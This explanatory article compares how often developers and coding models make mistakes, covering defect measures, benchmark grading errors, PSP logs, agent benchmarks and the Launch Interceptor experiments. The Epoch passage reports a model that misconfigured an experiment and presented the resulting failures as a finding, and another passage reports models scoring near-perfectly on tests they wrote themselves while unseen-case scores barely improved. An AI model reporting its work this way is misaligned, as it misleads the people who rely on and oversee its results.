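# Human and language-model errors in software tasks, and what they mean for review

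## What counts as a mistake in software work, and how it is counted

Programmers make mistakes, and much of software engineering consists of ways to prevent them, find them and limit the damage. In the 2020s programmers began using large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text, to write some of their code. Both people and models make mistakes, even on small tasks with clear instructions. How a team should check its code depends partly on how often each makes mistakes, what kinds they make, and whether they make the same ones, because a reviewer who overlooks the same problems as the programmer adds little.

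The published figures are hard to compare because they count different things. Mathur, in a textbook on software testing, notes that even the word "error" has no widely accepted precise definition. ISTQB's *Certified Tester Foundation Level Syllabus* (2024), the introductory text of an international body that certifies software testers, describes how people's mistakes produce defects in the work, which may then cause failures when the software runs.

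### One small change, from request to release

In an invented example, an open-source invoicing program has a function, `parse_date`, that turns typed text into a calendar date. It handles 2026-12-25 but stops with an error at 25/12/2026. A user reports this on the project's website and asks for the function to accept dates with slashes, day first. That report is the problem statement, the text that describes what the programmer, human or model, should build or fix.

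The specification is the full set of requirements the program must meet, including any that the problem statement leaves out. A competent programmer would infer that the old format must keep working and that 31/02/2026 must not turn into a day in March. But suppose the project's maintainers, the developers with the authority to accept or refuse changes, also want 25/12/68 to mean 1968 and will judge the result on it. Neither the report nor the existing code mentions two-digit years. Whoever wrote the problem statement has then made the mistake of underspecifying it, which means leaving out a requirement that counts in the judgement and that nobody could reasonably infer.

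The code itself may come from a volunteer or from a coding agent, a language model that reads files, runs commands and edits code by itself over many steps. An agent needs a harness, the software that gives the model tools and runs it. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* says that anyone who evaluates an agent evaluates the harness and the model together, so the same model can do better or worse in a different harness.

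Suppose the author has to check whether 29 February exists in a given year and writes that every fourth year is a leap year. The real calendar skips 1900, 2100 and 2200. The code now contains a defect, a fault in the code whether or not it has yet caused wrong behaviour. A failure is one case in which the program gives the wrong output for an input, and this defect causes none until somebody types a date such as 29/02/2100 and the program accepts it. Some defects never cause a failure at all, as ISTQB points out. (The syllabus also applies "defect" to faults in documents and test scripts, a wider use than the one here.)

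A test feeds an input to the code and compares the output with the expected answer. The person who writes the test can also make mistakes, such as entering 4 March instead of 3 April as the expected answer for 03/04/2026, or leaving out century years. Hand-written tests cover only a few inputs. Checking thousands or millions requires an oracle, a trusted program or rule that supplies the right answer for every test input. A long-established calendar library could serve as the oracle here, but if it had the leap-year rule wrong, correct programs would fail the tests.

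The author now submits the work as a pull request, a proposed code change that is reviewed before it joins the main code. A maintainer may overlook the leap-year rule, or may reject correct code, perhaps after misreading 03/04/2026 as an American date. Mathur gives a similar case, in which a tester looks at the output of a correct sorting program and concludes that the program is wrong. The catch rate is the share of existing defects that a review finds. If the pull request contains five defects and the maintainer finds three, the catch rate is 60%.

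A release can also go wrong. If someone packages the program from an old copy of the code, users still get the original error even though the fix was fine. The escape rate, the share of work that still contains a mistake after review, is closer to what matters to users. It depends on both the reviewers and the work they receive. If 20 of 100 changes have one defect each, reviewers who catch 60% of defects let 8 through, an escape rate of 8%. If 50 of the 100 changes have one defect each, the same reviewers let 20 through, and the escape rate rises to 20%.

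A benchmark is a fixed collection of tasks with automatic scoring. The best known in this field is SWE-bench, which draws on real reports and fixes from open-source Python projects. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the model receives the text of the original report and the code as it stood before the fix. It does not see the tests that will grade its solution, so they are called hidden tests. Some of them fail on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed. Others pass both before and after the fix, and check that the change has not broken other parts of the program. The original human fix is called the reference patch, or often the gold patch.

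### Four measures that do not convert

The oldest measure divides the number of defects by the length of the code, usually in thousands of lines. The IEEE Computer Society's *Guide to the Software Engineering Body of Knowledge* (2024) describes it as the number of faults found divided by the size of the software. Because it counts only the faults found, a team that searches harder reports a worse figure for the same code.

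Benchmarks mostly report the share of tasks failed. In SWE-bench, for example, a solution passes only if every test passes, so a program that gets one date wrong and a program that will not start each count as one failed task.

To count failures per million inputs, researchers run a finished program and compare its answers with an oracle's. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, used a task whose answer consists of 241 yes-or-no values, and counted a failure whenever any value differed from the oracle's. They first screened out every program that failed any of 200 trial cases, then ran the rest on a million random inputs, so the measure describes programs that already work nearly all the time.

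The last measure is the share of changes that reviewers reject. In *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, maintainers either accepted pull requests or asked for changes. When they asked for changes, they gave one main reason, which was that the pull request did not do its job, broke other code, or had poor code quality. Poor-quality code can still produce correct output, and reviewers also disagree with one another.

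The date example shows how much the measures can differ. Combining 31 days, 12 months and the 400 years from 1801 to 2200 gives 148,800 inputs, including impossible dates that the program should reject. The "leap-year" version, which has the defect described above, gets three inputs wrong. A "month-first" version reads the first number as the month whenever it can. It handles 25/12/2026 correctly because there is no month 25, but it misreads 132 day-and-month pairs in every year, or 52,800 inputs in all. Suppose the hidden tests contain only 25/12/2026 and 03/04/2026.

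| Invented version of the change | Defects per 1,000 lines | Task failed? | Failures per million inputs | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leap-year, 40 lines | 25 | No | 20 | Accepts |
| Month-first, 40 lines | 25 | Yes | 354,839 | Refuses |
| Month-first, padded to 80 lines | 12.5 | Yes | 354,839 | Refuses |
| Correct, but 80 lines that duplicate existing code | 0 | No | 0 | Refuses |

The leap-year and month-first versions have the same defect density, but the month-first version fails 17,600 times as often. Padding the code halves its defect density without changing anything for the user. Adding 29/02/2100 to the hidden tests would make the leap-year version fail them, though its failure rate would still be 20 per million. The reviewer rejects a program that has no defects, for a reason the other columns don't measure.

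Even over many tasks, the share of tasks failed does not determine the number of defects. Suppose ten changes, one per task, contain five defects, and the tests expose all five. The share of tasks failed is 10% if all the defects are in one change and 50% if each is in a different change.

The number of failures per million also depends on which inputs the program receives. An invoicing program that only handles dates from 2001 to 2099 would never trigger the leap-year defect, so its failure rate would be zero. According to the IEEE Computer Society guide, a reliability estimate holds for a particular operational profile, meaning how often each input occurs in real use. It is also hard to infer defects from failures. The guide notes that no theoretical criterion determines which fault caused an observed failure, because several different repairs may each remove it, and suggests speaking of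 failure-causing inputs instead. The IEEE, the engineers' professional body, also lists defect density and failure rate separately in its 982.1 dictionary of software measures, each with its own data and calculation.

When several programs run on the same inputs, coincident failures can also be counted. A coincident failure is an input on which two or more separately written programs fail. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) examined a safety scheme that runs several versions of a program side by side and uses the majority answer. The scheme's benefit depends on the versions failing independently. If two date programs each failed independently on 20 inputs per million, they would fail together on about 0.0004 inputs per million. If all those failures arose because both programmers believed that every fourth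 year is a leap year, the programs would fail together on all 20. Neither the programs' individual failure rates nor the other three measures can distinguish these cases. A reviewer who shares the programmer's wrong belief about the calendar may likewise miss the error.

### When the verdict is wrong

Tests give a verdict on code, and the verdict can be wrong in two directions.

| | Tests pass | Tests fail |
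|---|---|---|
| **Correct code** | Right verdict | False rejection |
| **Incorrect code** | False pass | Right verdict |

A false rejection is a correct solution that the tests mark as wrong. For example, the reference patch might put the new logic in a helper function called `split_slashes`, which a hidden test calls by name. If another programmer solves the problem inside `parse_date` without creating the helper, the test fails even though the code parses dates correctly.

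A false pass is a wrong or incomplete solution that the tests mark as right, like the leap-year version above. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) explains that false passes can occur because the benchmark's grader runs the test files that the original human change modified, and those files may not cover everything that a different solution could affect. More tests would reduce false passes but could not rule them out, because testing cannot prove that no defects remain.

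Rejecting correct solutions raises the measured failure rate and accepting incorrect ones lowers it, so the two errors can cancel out. Suppose 80 of 100 solutions are correct, and the tests wrongly fail 8 of those and wrongly pass 8 of the other 20. The measured failure rate is 20%, the same as the true rate, although 16 of the 100 verdicts are wrong. This is a practical concern because benchmark tests are often faulty.

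Two-digit years are a harder case. If the full specification includes a requirement about them that the problem statement omits, a programmer can do everything the statement asks and still fail a test. Whether that failure is a false rejection depends on the standard used. Anthropic advises that everything a grader checks should be clear from the task description, and that two experts should independently reach the same verdict on a solution. By that standard, the task is at fault and the failure should not count against the programmer.

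### What a fair comparison of people and models needs

A comparison between people and models needs to give both the same problem statement, tools, time and background information. A maintainer with ten years on a project knows how it handles two-digit years, while a newcomer or an agent does not. A model can also have an advantage, because public code is common training material and the model may have seen the reference patch before the test.

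An agent's measured failure rate depends on how many attempts it gets and how many of them must succeed. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that succeeds in 75% of its attempts at a task, so its failure rate on a single attempt is 25%. If three attempts must all succeed, the chance of success is 0.75 cubed, about 42%, and the failure rate is 58%. If only one of the three must succeed, the chance of success is above 98% and the failure rate is under 2%. The 25% is the appropriate figure to compare with the failure rate of a person who tries once.

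Developers and models should have the same chance to ask questions and revise. In real projects, developers ask what a report means, get comments on a draft and try again, but most benchmarks allow models none of this. METR says its analysis does not compare AI and humans in equal conditions, because the models had one attempt at a solution while human developers usually iterate with feedback.

Finally, the grader must be the same for people and models and must favour neither. Benchmarks made from past fixes favour the human side. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026) reports that SWE-bench Verified, a subset of SWE-bench that software engineers checked by hand, includes only changes that the project had accepted and that made at least one failing test pass. The human solutions therefore all pass by design, and their perfect score doesn't show how often people get such tasks wrong.

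Most published comparisons miss at least one of these conditions, and many reports do not give enough detail for a reader to check. Reporting is also poor in neighbouring fields. *HumanVQA* (2026) examined 101 reports on benchmarks for models that handle images and text, and of the 49 that included a human baseline, only one stated a time limit. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, calls for developers to state who the human participants were, what resources they had, and how their test differed from the model's. Software comparisons need the same details. *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) draws on an older distinction from psychology between performance (what someone does on a given test) and competence (what they are able to do). When the conditions differ, a gap in performance may come from how the experimenters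 gave the test rather than from a difference in competence.

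## How often developers and current models get stated tasks wrong

Most figures on human mistakes come from developers who logged their own work or from the histories of large projects, while most figures on model mistakes come from benchmarks. Only a few researchers have given people and models the same tasks.

### What engineers log about their own mistakes

The most detailed records of human error come from the Personal Software Process (PSP), devised by Watts Humphrey of Carnegie Mellon University. An engineer following PSP plans the program, designs it in detail, reviews the design, writes the code, reviews the code, compiles it and runs unit tests, which check the small piece of code just written. For each defect, the engineer records its type, the phases in which it arose and was removed, and the minutes spent finding and fixing it. A mistake counts only if it outlasts the phase in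 which the engineer made it. For example, the engineer doesn't log a mistyped variable name corrected while still coding, but does log one found in the code review.

Humphrey (1996) writes in *Introduction to the Personal Software Process* that experienced engineers typically introduce about 50 to 250 defects per thousand lines of code. At that rate, the 40-line date change from the earlier example would involve two to ten defects. The rate is high because it includes mistakes that the engineer or the compiler catches minutes later, many of them trivial. Nichols, Tasistro and colleagues (2012) report in *TSP Symposium 2012 Proceedings* that around 40% of coding-phase defects in data from Personal Software Process courses were syntax errors. Current editors flag many of those as the programmer types.

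Users are affected more by what happens to these defects than by how many there were at the start. Vallespir and Nichols (2016), in *Quality Is Free, Personal Reviews Improve Software Quality at No Cost*, traced them through the logs of PSP courses taught between 2005 and 2010. They began with 133 engineers and kept 92 who had written in Java, C#, C++ or C, had usable logs and had recorded at least one defect. They used only the last three of the eight course exercises, in which the engineers followed the full process. About 46% of the defects arose in design and 52% in coding.

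| Phase in which engineers found the defect | Defects made in design | Defects made in coding |
|---|---|---|
| Design review | 53.4% | – |
| Coding | 9.6% | – |
| Code review | 8.9% | 62.0% |
| Compiling | 2.5% | 16.6% |
| Unit testing | 25.7% | 21.4% |

Engineers differed a great deal from one another, but on average their design reviews caught 53% of the design defects and their code reviews caught 62% of the coding defects. Code reviews were much worse at catching design defects. On average, about 37% of design defects were still present when code review began, and it found roughly a quarter of those. Vallespir and Nichols say that design defects usually have a different character from coding defects and are easier to miss in a code review.

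About a quarter of the design defects and a fifth of the coding defects lasted until unit testing. Removing a design defect took an average of 23 minutes in unit testing, compared with about 5 in design review. Removing a coding defect took an average of 14 minutes in unit testing, compared with about 2 in code review. Vallespir and Nichols warn that these times describe different defects, and part of the gap may arise because the hardest defects survive longest.

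The percentages also make the reviews look better than they were, because they cover only defects that somebody found. The course ended with unit testing, so the table omits anything the tests missed. Vallespir and Nichols use the working assumption that unit tests find half of the defects that reach them. The catch rates of the two reviews then fall to about 43% and 51%, and of every 100 defects, 38 reach unit testing and 19 remain afterwards. Vallespir and Nichols also cite the software researcher Capers Jones, whose data put the usual catch rate of unit tests nearer 30%, which would leave about 35 of every 100 defects in the program.

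Humphrey's range and the lower estimate of 19% together imply that a 40-line change would still contain 0.4 to 1.9 defects after its author had reviewed and tested it. These figures are rough because the two sources describe different engineers.

The course differed from ordinary work. Each exercise was small enough to finish in an afternoon, the engineers were still learning the method, many ran only the minimum tests, and no colleague reviewed their code. The process starts after somebody has settled the requirements, so the data leave out mistakes about what the program should do. The figures therefore describe how often people go wrong on a stated task.

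### Bug fixes that were wrong

PSP logs stop well before release. In *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?*, Yin, Yuan and colleagues sampled fixes for bugs found after release in Linux, OpenSolaris, FreeBSD and a commercial operating system. At least 14.8% to 24.4% of those fixes were wrong and affected users.

Developers did worst on concurrency bugs, getting 39% of the fixes wrong. These bugs arise when parts of a program that run at the same time interfere with each other. In the invoicing program, two users might press "create invoice" at the same moment and receive the same invoice number. They are hard to test for because they depend on timing, so a faulty fix can pass the same test a hundred times.

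Yin and colleagues also report that the developers and reviewers of wrong fixes usually didn't know enough about the code involved. In 27% of cases, the developer had never touched the files that needed changing. That figure alone doesn't show that unfamiliarity caused the errors, because newcomers to a file may also have written 27% of the correct fixes.

The 14.8% to 24.4% is an escape rate, meaning it counts mistakes that got past the developers' own checks and reached users. It is a minimum, because a wrong fix that nobody noticed counts as correct. But routine changes to an invoicing program probably go wrong less often, because operating system code is difficult and the original developers had already missed every bug in the sample. The sample doesn't separate clear bug reports from vague ones, so some of the wrong fixes may have started from a vague report.

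### Most checks passed, far fewer whole tasks

Benchmarks for models usually score only the finished work. *GAMEASG-BENCH* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) asked coding agents to build 47 small browser games. For each game, the agent received a written design and a second document defining an interface that lets a test program set up a situation in the game, perform a player's action and read the result. The agent therefore had a description of what the tests could access, which removes one common cause of false rejections.

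To succeed at a task, an agent had to pass every required check. The 47 tasks had 972 of these checks, about 20.7 per task. Of these, 336 looked for required patterns in the source code, 102 tested whether the game started and offered the interface, and 534 tested the core of the game in a real browser.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, running in the company's Codex CLI harness, was the best of the nine combinations of model and harness. It passed 98.0% of the source checks, 99.0% of the start-up checks and 92.7% of the core checks. It passed all the required checks on 26 of the 47 tasks, or 55%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 did so on 24 tasks, and the weakest model did so on 7.

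A gap between the two kinds of score is unavoidable. If a program passes each check with probability *p*, and the checks are independent of one another, it passes all *n* of them with probability *pⁿ*. Weighted by the number of checks in each group, GPT-6 Astra's pass rate was about 95.2%. Raised to the power of 20.7, that gives 36%, or 17 tasks out of 47. (The figure would be slightly higher with the exact number of checks in each task, because tasks with few checks gain more than tasks with many lose.)

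The model completed 26 tasks. It failed roughly 47 required checks across 21 games, whereas independent failures would have spread over about 30, so its failures must have clustered. Failures would cluster if some games are harder than others, or if a single defect can fail several checks. In *Diner Dasher*, a game about serving restaurant customers, GPT-6 Astra's version passed all the source, start-up and optional checks. However, it failed the checks for dragging with a mouse and by touch, so a player could not have served customers by dragging.

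*MLOps-Bench* (Tran, Patel and colleagues, 2026) provides a second case with an older model. Its 187 evaluation tasks require changes to existing machine-learning projects, such as rejecting invalid data or recording how a model was trained. Each task has about seven tests. Some check the new behaviour and others check that the old behaviour still works.

| | GPT-6 Astra, browser games | GPT-5.5, machine-learning projects |
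|---|---|---|
| Required checks per task | 20.7 | 6.9 |
| Single checks passed | 95.2% | 68.7% |
| Whole tasks, if failures were independent | 36% | 7% |
| Whole tasks actually passed | 55% | 31% |

The clustering is stronger for GPT-5.5, which completed more than four times as many tasks as it would have if failures were independent. One likely reason is that a change that stops a module from loading can make every test that uses the module fail. Tran and colleagues attribute about a fifth of the failed tasks to missing or broken imports.

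To complete 90% of tasks with 20.7 independent checks each, a model would need to pass 99.5% of the checks. A developer who gets 95% of the requirements right will also hand in many programs with something wrong. The benchmark has no human entrants, so it is unknown how many of these games a human developer would get entirely right. Each task has a reference version that passes every required check, but these versions are not evidence of how often developers succeed, because the benchmark's makers accepted only versions that passed, as with the reference patches in SWE-bench.

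Each model tried each of the 47 tasks only once. Sampling error alone gives the 55% a range of about 41% to 69%, so the two-task lead over Claude Opus 5 means little. The source checks are also cruder than the others because they search the program's text for patterns, so a game that fails one might still play well. Of GPT-6 Astra's 21 failed games, seven failed at least one source check and may have had no other fault. The other 14 failed when the tests ran them in a browser.

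Working conditions changed the results more than the choice between the leading models did. Zhang and colleagues found that another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, completed 18 of the 47 tasks with full access to tools, but only 6 to 9 when it could only write files, with or without a syntax checker. It also completed 18 tasks in each of two harnesses, but only 10 were the same, so 26 tasks succeeded in at least one harness. One run in each harness is too few to separate the harness's effect on which tasks succeeded from chance.

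The logs of those runs also contain mistakes that the scores don't count. While building a game called *Sortie* in Codex CLI, the model found through its own tests that mouse positions were offset. In Claude Code, Anthropic's harness, it found that items kept their old state after a restart. It fixed both problems, and both games count as successes. A PSP engineer who found the same problems in unit testing would have logged two defects. Benchmark scores therefore have no equivalent of Humphrey's 50 to 250 defects per thousand lines. They are closer to the number of defects that remain after the engineer's own tests.

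### Models on an employer's own work

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, has graded models on work its own staff regularly do, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. Only part of this is software work, but Epoch judged the results by whether it would accept them from an employee, a standard that benchmarks seldom apply.

Hong, Burnham and Bye reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* (October 2026) that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the items on the grading lists. They add that Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every task if a person had submitted it, so, as with the games, the models did much worse on whole tasks than on individual items.

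In one task, GPT-6 Astra was asked to run a pilot experiment on other models. It set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return any answer, then presented those failures as a main finding about the models. The mistake would have been easy to miss because nothing had crashed, and a reader who saw only the write-up would have had little reason to doubt the finding.

The models did better on clearly defined work, including coding and data analysis, than on open-ended work that calls for judgement. Hong and colleagues had dropped the task of making basic charts because Fable 5.1 produced an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time, and Epoch now partly automates that job. If an evaluator removes tasks once a model can do them, the remaining tasks will always show a low success rate. This test therefore doesn't show that models fail at everything Epoch's staff do.

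In the next round, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the two that lead Epoch's combined index of benchmarks, and found that none met the employee standard.

An employee standard, however, doesn't measure how often people make mistakes. Reviewers also correct employees' first drafts, and a fair comparison would count how often.

### People and models on the same tasks

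In *AppSci-Bench*, Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues (2026) gave people and a model the same tasks, each of which was to build a working AI agent for a business, such as one that checks supplier invoices against contracts. The builder could question a customer, simulated by a language model, who gave a broad description at first and revealed details only when asked. The researchers then scored the finished agent from 0 to 1 on cases the builder had not seen.

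Two people attempted each of the seven tasks, and no one attempted a task they had written. They had about four hours and could use Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8. For comparison, Opus 4.8 worked alone with a three-hour limit.

| What the agent had to do | Two human attempts | Opus 4.8 alone, mean of three |
|---|---|---|
| Check supplier invoices | 0.99, 0.99 | 0.72 |
| Turn customer calls into records | 0.45, 0.74 | 0.64 |
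| Find policy violations in documents | 0.43, 0.66 | 0.35 |
| Make slides | 0.43, 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Serve airline customers | 0.56, 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Answer questions from customer records | 0.51, 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Serve bank customers | 0.09, 0.21 | 0.09 |

Averaged over the tasks, people scored 0.58 and the model 0.54. The better of the two people beat the model on six of the seven tasks, but the average human score was higher than the model's on only four, including airline service, where the difference was 0.01. People and the model tended to score low on the same tasks, such as serving bank customers, and the correlation between their scores was about 0.81.

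This comparison meets several conditions for a fair test, since both sides started from the same description, could ask the same customer questions, had similar time and were scored by the same grader. The tools were unequal, though, because the people had the model's help and the model worked alone. The result therefore shows what a person adds to Opus 4.8, but little about what a person can do without it. The model's average also covers only successful builds, whereas people's poor attempts stayed in the data. With two people per task, one unusually good or bad participant could reverse the result in a row of the table.

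Some of the low scores probably reflect questions the builder never asked. The tasks were not fully stated at the outset, so a builder who missed a requirement could lose points even with flawless code. People drew out 83% of the requirements the customer withheld, compared with 59% for Opus 4.8 and 65% for Opus 5.

The models also misjudged their own work. Srivastava and colleagues had them write a small set of tests and use it to improve their builds. In 65% of builds, the model reached a near-perfect score on its own tests. When Opus 4.8 revised its work using its tests, its score on them rose by 16.9 points on average, while its score on the unseen cases rose by 3.2. PSP engineers also review their own work, with mixed success, but their logs don't include a comparable self-assigned grade.

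The other comparison concerns reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does from its compiled machine code alone. In *Humans vs. Machines*, Doria, De Rosa and colleagues (2026) gave nine models two small programs that 48 people had analysed in an earlier study by Basque and colleagues. To solve one program, RPC, an analyst had to notice, among other things, that it generated passwords from the clock. The other, Secrets, was an encrypted file manager with a security hole. Each analysis received up to seven points for what the analyst had understood.

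| | RPC | Secrets |
|---|---|---|
| Ten best people | 6.7 | 5.5 |
| Middle 28 people | 4.2 | 3.3 |
| Ten weakest people | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 6.8 | 6.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6.6 | 6.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 6.6 | 6.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.2 | 3.2 |

Doria and colleagues tested whether they could rule out that a model was more than one point worse than the ten best people. They could rule this out for GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3 on both programs, but not for the other six models. Those three models needed about 11 minutes per program, while the ten best people took 75 minutes on RPC and 47 on Secrets.

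The ten best people missed 4% of the points on RPC and 21% on Secrets, while GPT-5.5 Pro missed 3% and 14%. The average across all 48 people was 40% and 54%. The leading models are therefore level with the best people but far ahead of the average participant.

Doria and colleagues picked the ten best analysts separately for each program by dividing score by time, so a slow analyst with full marks could have been left out. Still, the top fifth, chosen after the results were in, is a demanding standard for the models, and three of them reached it.

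The programs, the scoring list and the main analysis tool were the same for people and models, and neither could run the programs. However, some of the people may have had a model's help, because the earlier study was about how people work with language models and the ranking includes all 48 participants. The grading is also uncertain, because it was done by a model, GPT-5.1. It agreed with human annotators on 94.5% of a sample of its decisions on the models' analyses, which implies an average of about 0.4 wrong decisions in a seven-point analysis, so differences of a few tenths of a point between the best people and the best models are too small to interpret.

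A test on two programs is narrow, although most participants considered them representative of real software. The test is relevant to review because reviewers also have to understand code that somebody else wrote. But a person or model that understands a program may still make mistakes when changing it.

### Who errs more

Between 15% and 24% of the operating-system fixes were wrong, and GPT-6 Astra got 45% of the browser games wrong, but these rates don't show that models err more often than developers. Developers had tested the fixes before release, and a wrong fix counted only if someone later noticed it. The model built each game from scratch, could submit only once, and failed if any of about 21 checks failed. Under the same rule, people might fail more or fewer of the games than the model did.

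The two shared tests are better evidence. They don't show that skilled developers, as a group, make fewer mistakes than the leading models on small, self-contained tasks. In reverse engineering, three models matched the best fifth of the people. In the agent-building test, people who could use Opus 4.8 did only slightly better than Opus 4.8 alone. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models than those in either test, so the results more likely understate than overstate what models can do now.

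Neither test supports a general claim that models make fewer mistakes than people, because both are small and only one involved writing software. On larger jobs with many requirements, even leading models often get something wrong, and no error rate is available for people on the same jobs.

Scores also vary more within each group than between the best people and the best models. On the RPC program, the ten best people averaged five points more than the ten weakest, and the models' scores ranged from 0 to 6.8. When a team decides how closely to check a piece of work, it is more useful to know which person or model produced it than whether a person or a model did.

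A more exact comparison needs people and models to write programs separately from the same full specification, and an oracle that counts every failure on the same scale. Researchers have done this with a missile-defence task called the Launch Interceptor problem.

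## The same specification given to people and to coding agents

In the Launch Interceptor problem, a program reads radar data and decides whether to launch a missile at an incoming threat. Students wrote the program in the 1980s, and coding agents wrote it in 2026 from the same specification. Both times, researchers ran the finished programs on a million random inputs and compared the answers with an oracle's. They reported failures per million inputs and counted coincident failures.

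### What the program has to do

The specification, which Knight and Leveson printed in full, asks for a procedure called DECIDE. Its input includes 2 to 100 points on a plane, which stand for radar echoes, and 19 parameters such as lengths, radii and areas. The procedure has four steps:

1. It tests 15 geometric conditions. Condition 1 holds if any two consecutive points are farther apart than a given length. Condition 2 holds if any three consecutive points don't fit inside a circle of a given radius. Condition 9 applies the circle test to points that have a set number of other points between them.
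2. It combines the conditions in pairs. An input matrix of 15 rows and 15 columns gives the rule for each pair: both must hold, at least one must hold, or the pair doesn't matter and counts as true. The procedure writes the results into a second matrix of the same size.
3. It works out one value for each condition. The diagonal of the second matrix is also an input, and marks the conditions that matter this time. The value is true if the condition doesn't matter or if its whole row in the second matrix is true.
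4. It launches only if all 15 of those values are true.

Suppose condition 1 is false and condition 2 is true. If the rule for the pair requires both to hold, their entry in the second matrix is false, and there is no launch if either condition matters. If the rule requires only one to hold, the entry is true.

The second matrix has 225 entries. With the 15 row values and the launch decision, that makes 241 yes-or-no outputs, and one wrong output counts as a failure.

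The specification also requires programmers to compare all non-integer numbers using a supplied function that checks only the six most significant digits. An earlier experiment had shown that correct programs could disagree because they did the same arithmetic in different orders. The function was meant to prevent this, but it contributed to some of the failures.

### Twenty-seven students

Knight and Leveson gave the specification to 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine. The students worked alone and wrote in Pascal. They could consult reference books and ask questions by email, and if a question exposed a flaw in the specification, everyone received the answer. Each student had 15 sample inputs with the correct outputs. On average they spent about 5 hours reading, 16 designing and 27 debugging. Each program then had to pass its own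 set of 200 random test cases.

Six of the 27 programs never failed on the million inputs. (Ron and colleagues put the number of programs with failures at 24, but the original table lists 21.) Twenty-three, including those six, were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs, and the worst failed on 9,656. That program had about a 14% chance of passing 200 random tests, and a program that fails on 400 inputs per million would have a 92% chance of passing all 200.

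Twenty-one of the students estimated how reliable their programs were. Their estimates ranged from 75% to 100%, and most of the programs were more reliable than estimated.

### Sixty-nine agent runs

Ron and colleagues asked 23 models, running in five harnesses, to write the program once in each of Pascal, Python and Rust. The agents received the original specification, 15 examples, the comparison function and a short instruction.

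Of the 69 runs, 48 produced a program that passed 200 test cases. Of the other 21, 12 didn't deliver the required file, five produced programs that crashed immediately, and four produced programs that ran but gave wrong answers. The 17 runs with missing files or immediate crashes don't show whether the agent had understood the task.

| | Students | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested on a million inputs | 27 | 48 |
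| Programs that never failed | 6 (22%) | 27 (56%) |
| Median failures per million | 97 | 0 |
| Mean failures per million | 702 | 387.44 |
| Failures of the worst program | 9,656 | 10,469 |
| Mean without the worst program | 358 | 173 |
| Inputs on which two or more programs failed | 1,255 | 429 |

In each experiment, a single program produced more than half of the failures, so the means are a poor guide to a typical program. The median student program failed on 97 inputs per million, while the median agent program failed on none. OpenAI's Codex did best, with no failures in any of its 11 admitted programs.

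### How much overlap chance would produce

If two programs fail independently, the probability that both fail on the same input is the product of their failure rates. If each fails on 400 inputs per million, that is 0.0004 × 0.0004, or 0.16 joint failures per million inputs.

Both experiments used the same formulas to extend this to *N* programs with failure rates *p*₁ to *p*ₙ. The probability that no program fails on a given input is

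*P*₀ = (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₙ)

and the probability that exactly one fails is

*P*₁ = *P*₀ × [*p*₁/(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂/(1 − *p*₂) + … + *p*ₙ/(1 − *p*ₙ)]

The probability of a coincident failure is 1 − *P*₀ − *P*₁. Multiplying this by a million gives the expected number of coincident failures if the programs fail independently.

The formulas predict about 126 coincident failures for the students' programs, but Knight and Leveson counted 1,255. The formulas predict 115.36 for the agents' programs, but Ron and colleagues counted 429. Chance can't plausibly explain either excess, because the counts are about 100 and 29 standard deviations above the predictions.

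The detailed results suggest that agents share more of their failures than students do, even though the agents' count is only 3.7 times the prediction and the students' is ten times. The results are consistent with a pattern in which 18 of the 21 agent programs with any failures, including the worst one, failed on the same 419 inputs, two others failed together on ten more, and the last never failed together with another. This pattern gives 429 coincident failures. It also gives 5,452 groups of three programs, out of 17,296 possible, that have an input on which at least two of the three fail, exactly the number Ron and colleagues found.

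About 85 of the 115 predicted coincidences involve the worst program, because it failed so often. Without that program, the prediction drops to about 31, while the observed count stays at 429, about 14 times the prediction.

The students' overlap was more scattered. On 551 of their 1,255 shared inputs, only two programs failed. At most eight of the 27 programs failed on the same input, and that happened on two inputs.

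When failures are rare, even a slight correlation outweighs the chance overlap. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for two yes-or-no errors with correlation ρ:

*P*(both fail) = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

If two programs each fail on 400 inputs per million and their failures are independent, both fail on the same input 0.16 times per million. A correlation of 0.01 raises that to about 4.2, and a correlation of 1, where they fail on exactly the same inputs, raises it to 400.

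Programs can have correlated failures even if their programmers never communicate. *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (Almeida, Gashi and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard explanation, a model by Eckhardt and Lee in which some inputs are harder than others for everyone. Suppose 1,000 inputs in every million are hard, 40% of programmers get any given one of them wrong, and nobody gets the rest wrong. The average program then fails on 400 inputs per million. Two programs written separately fail together on 1,000 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 160 inputs per million, which is a thousand times as many as if their failures were independent.

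### Where the shared defects were

Knight and Leveson found 45 defects in the students' programs, and about half of them involved two or more programs. In one case, four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. This would make no difference with exact arithmetic, but the supplied function compared only six digits, and cosines hardly change near 180 degrees. The cosines of 3.1410 and 3.1415 radians, for example, both round to −1.00000.

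In another case, students had to determine whether three points lie on a straight line. They do if the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot one of the two cases. This made one program fail on 231 inputs and another on 37, all of which were among the 231.

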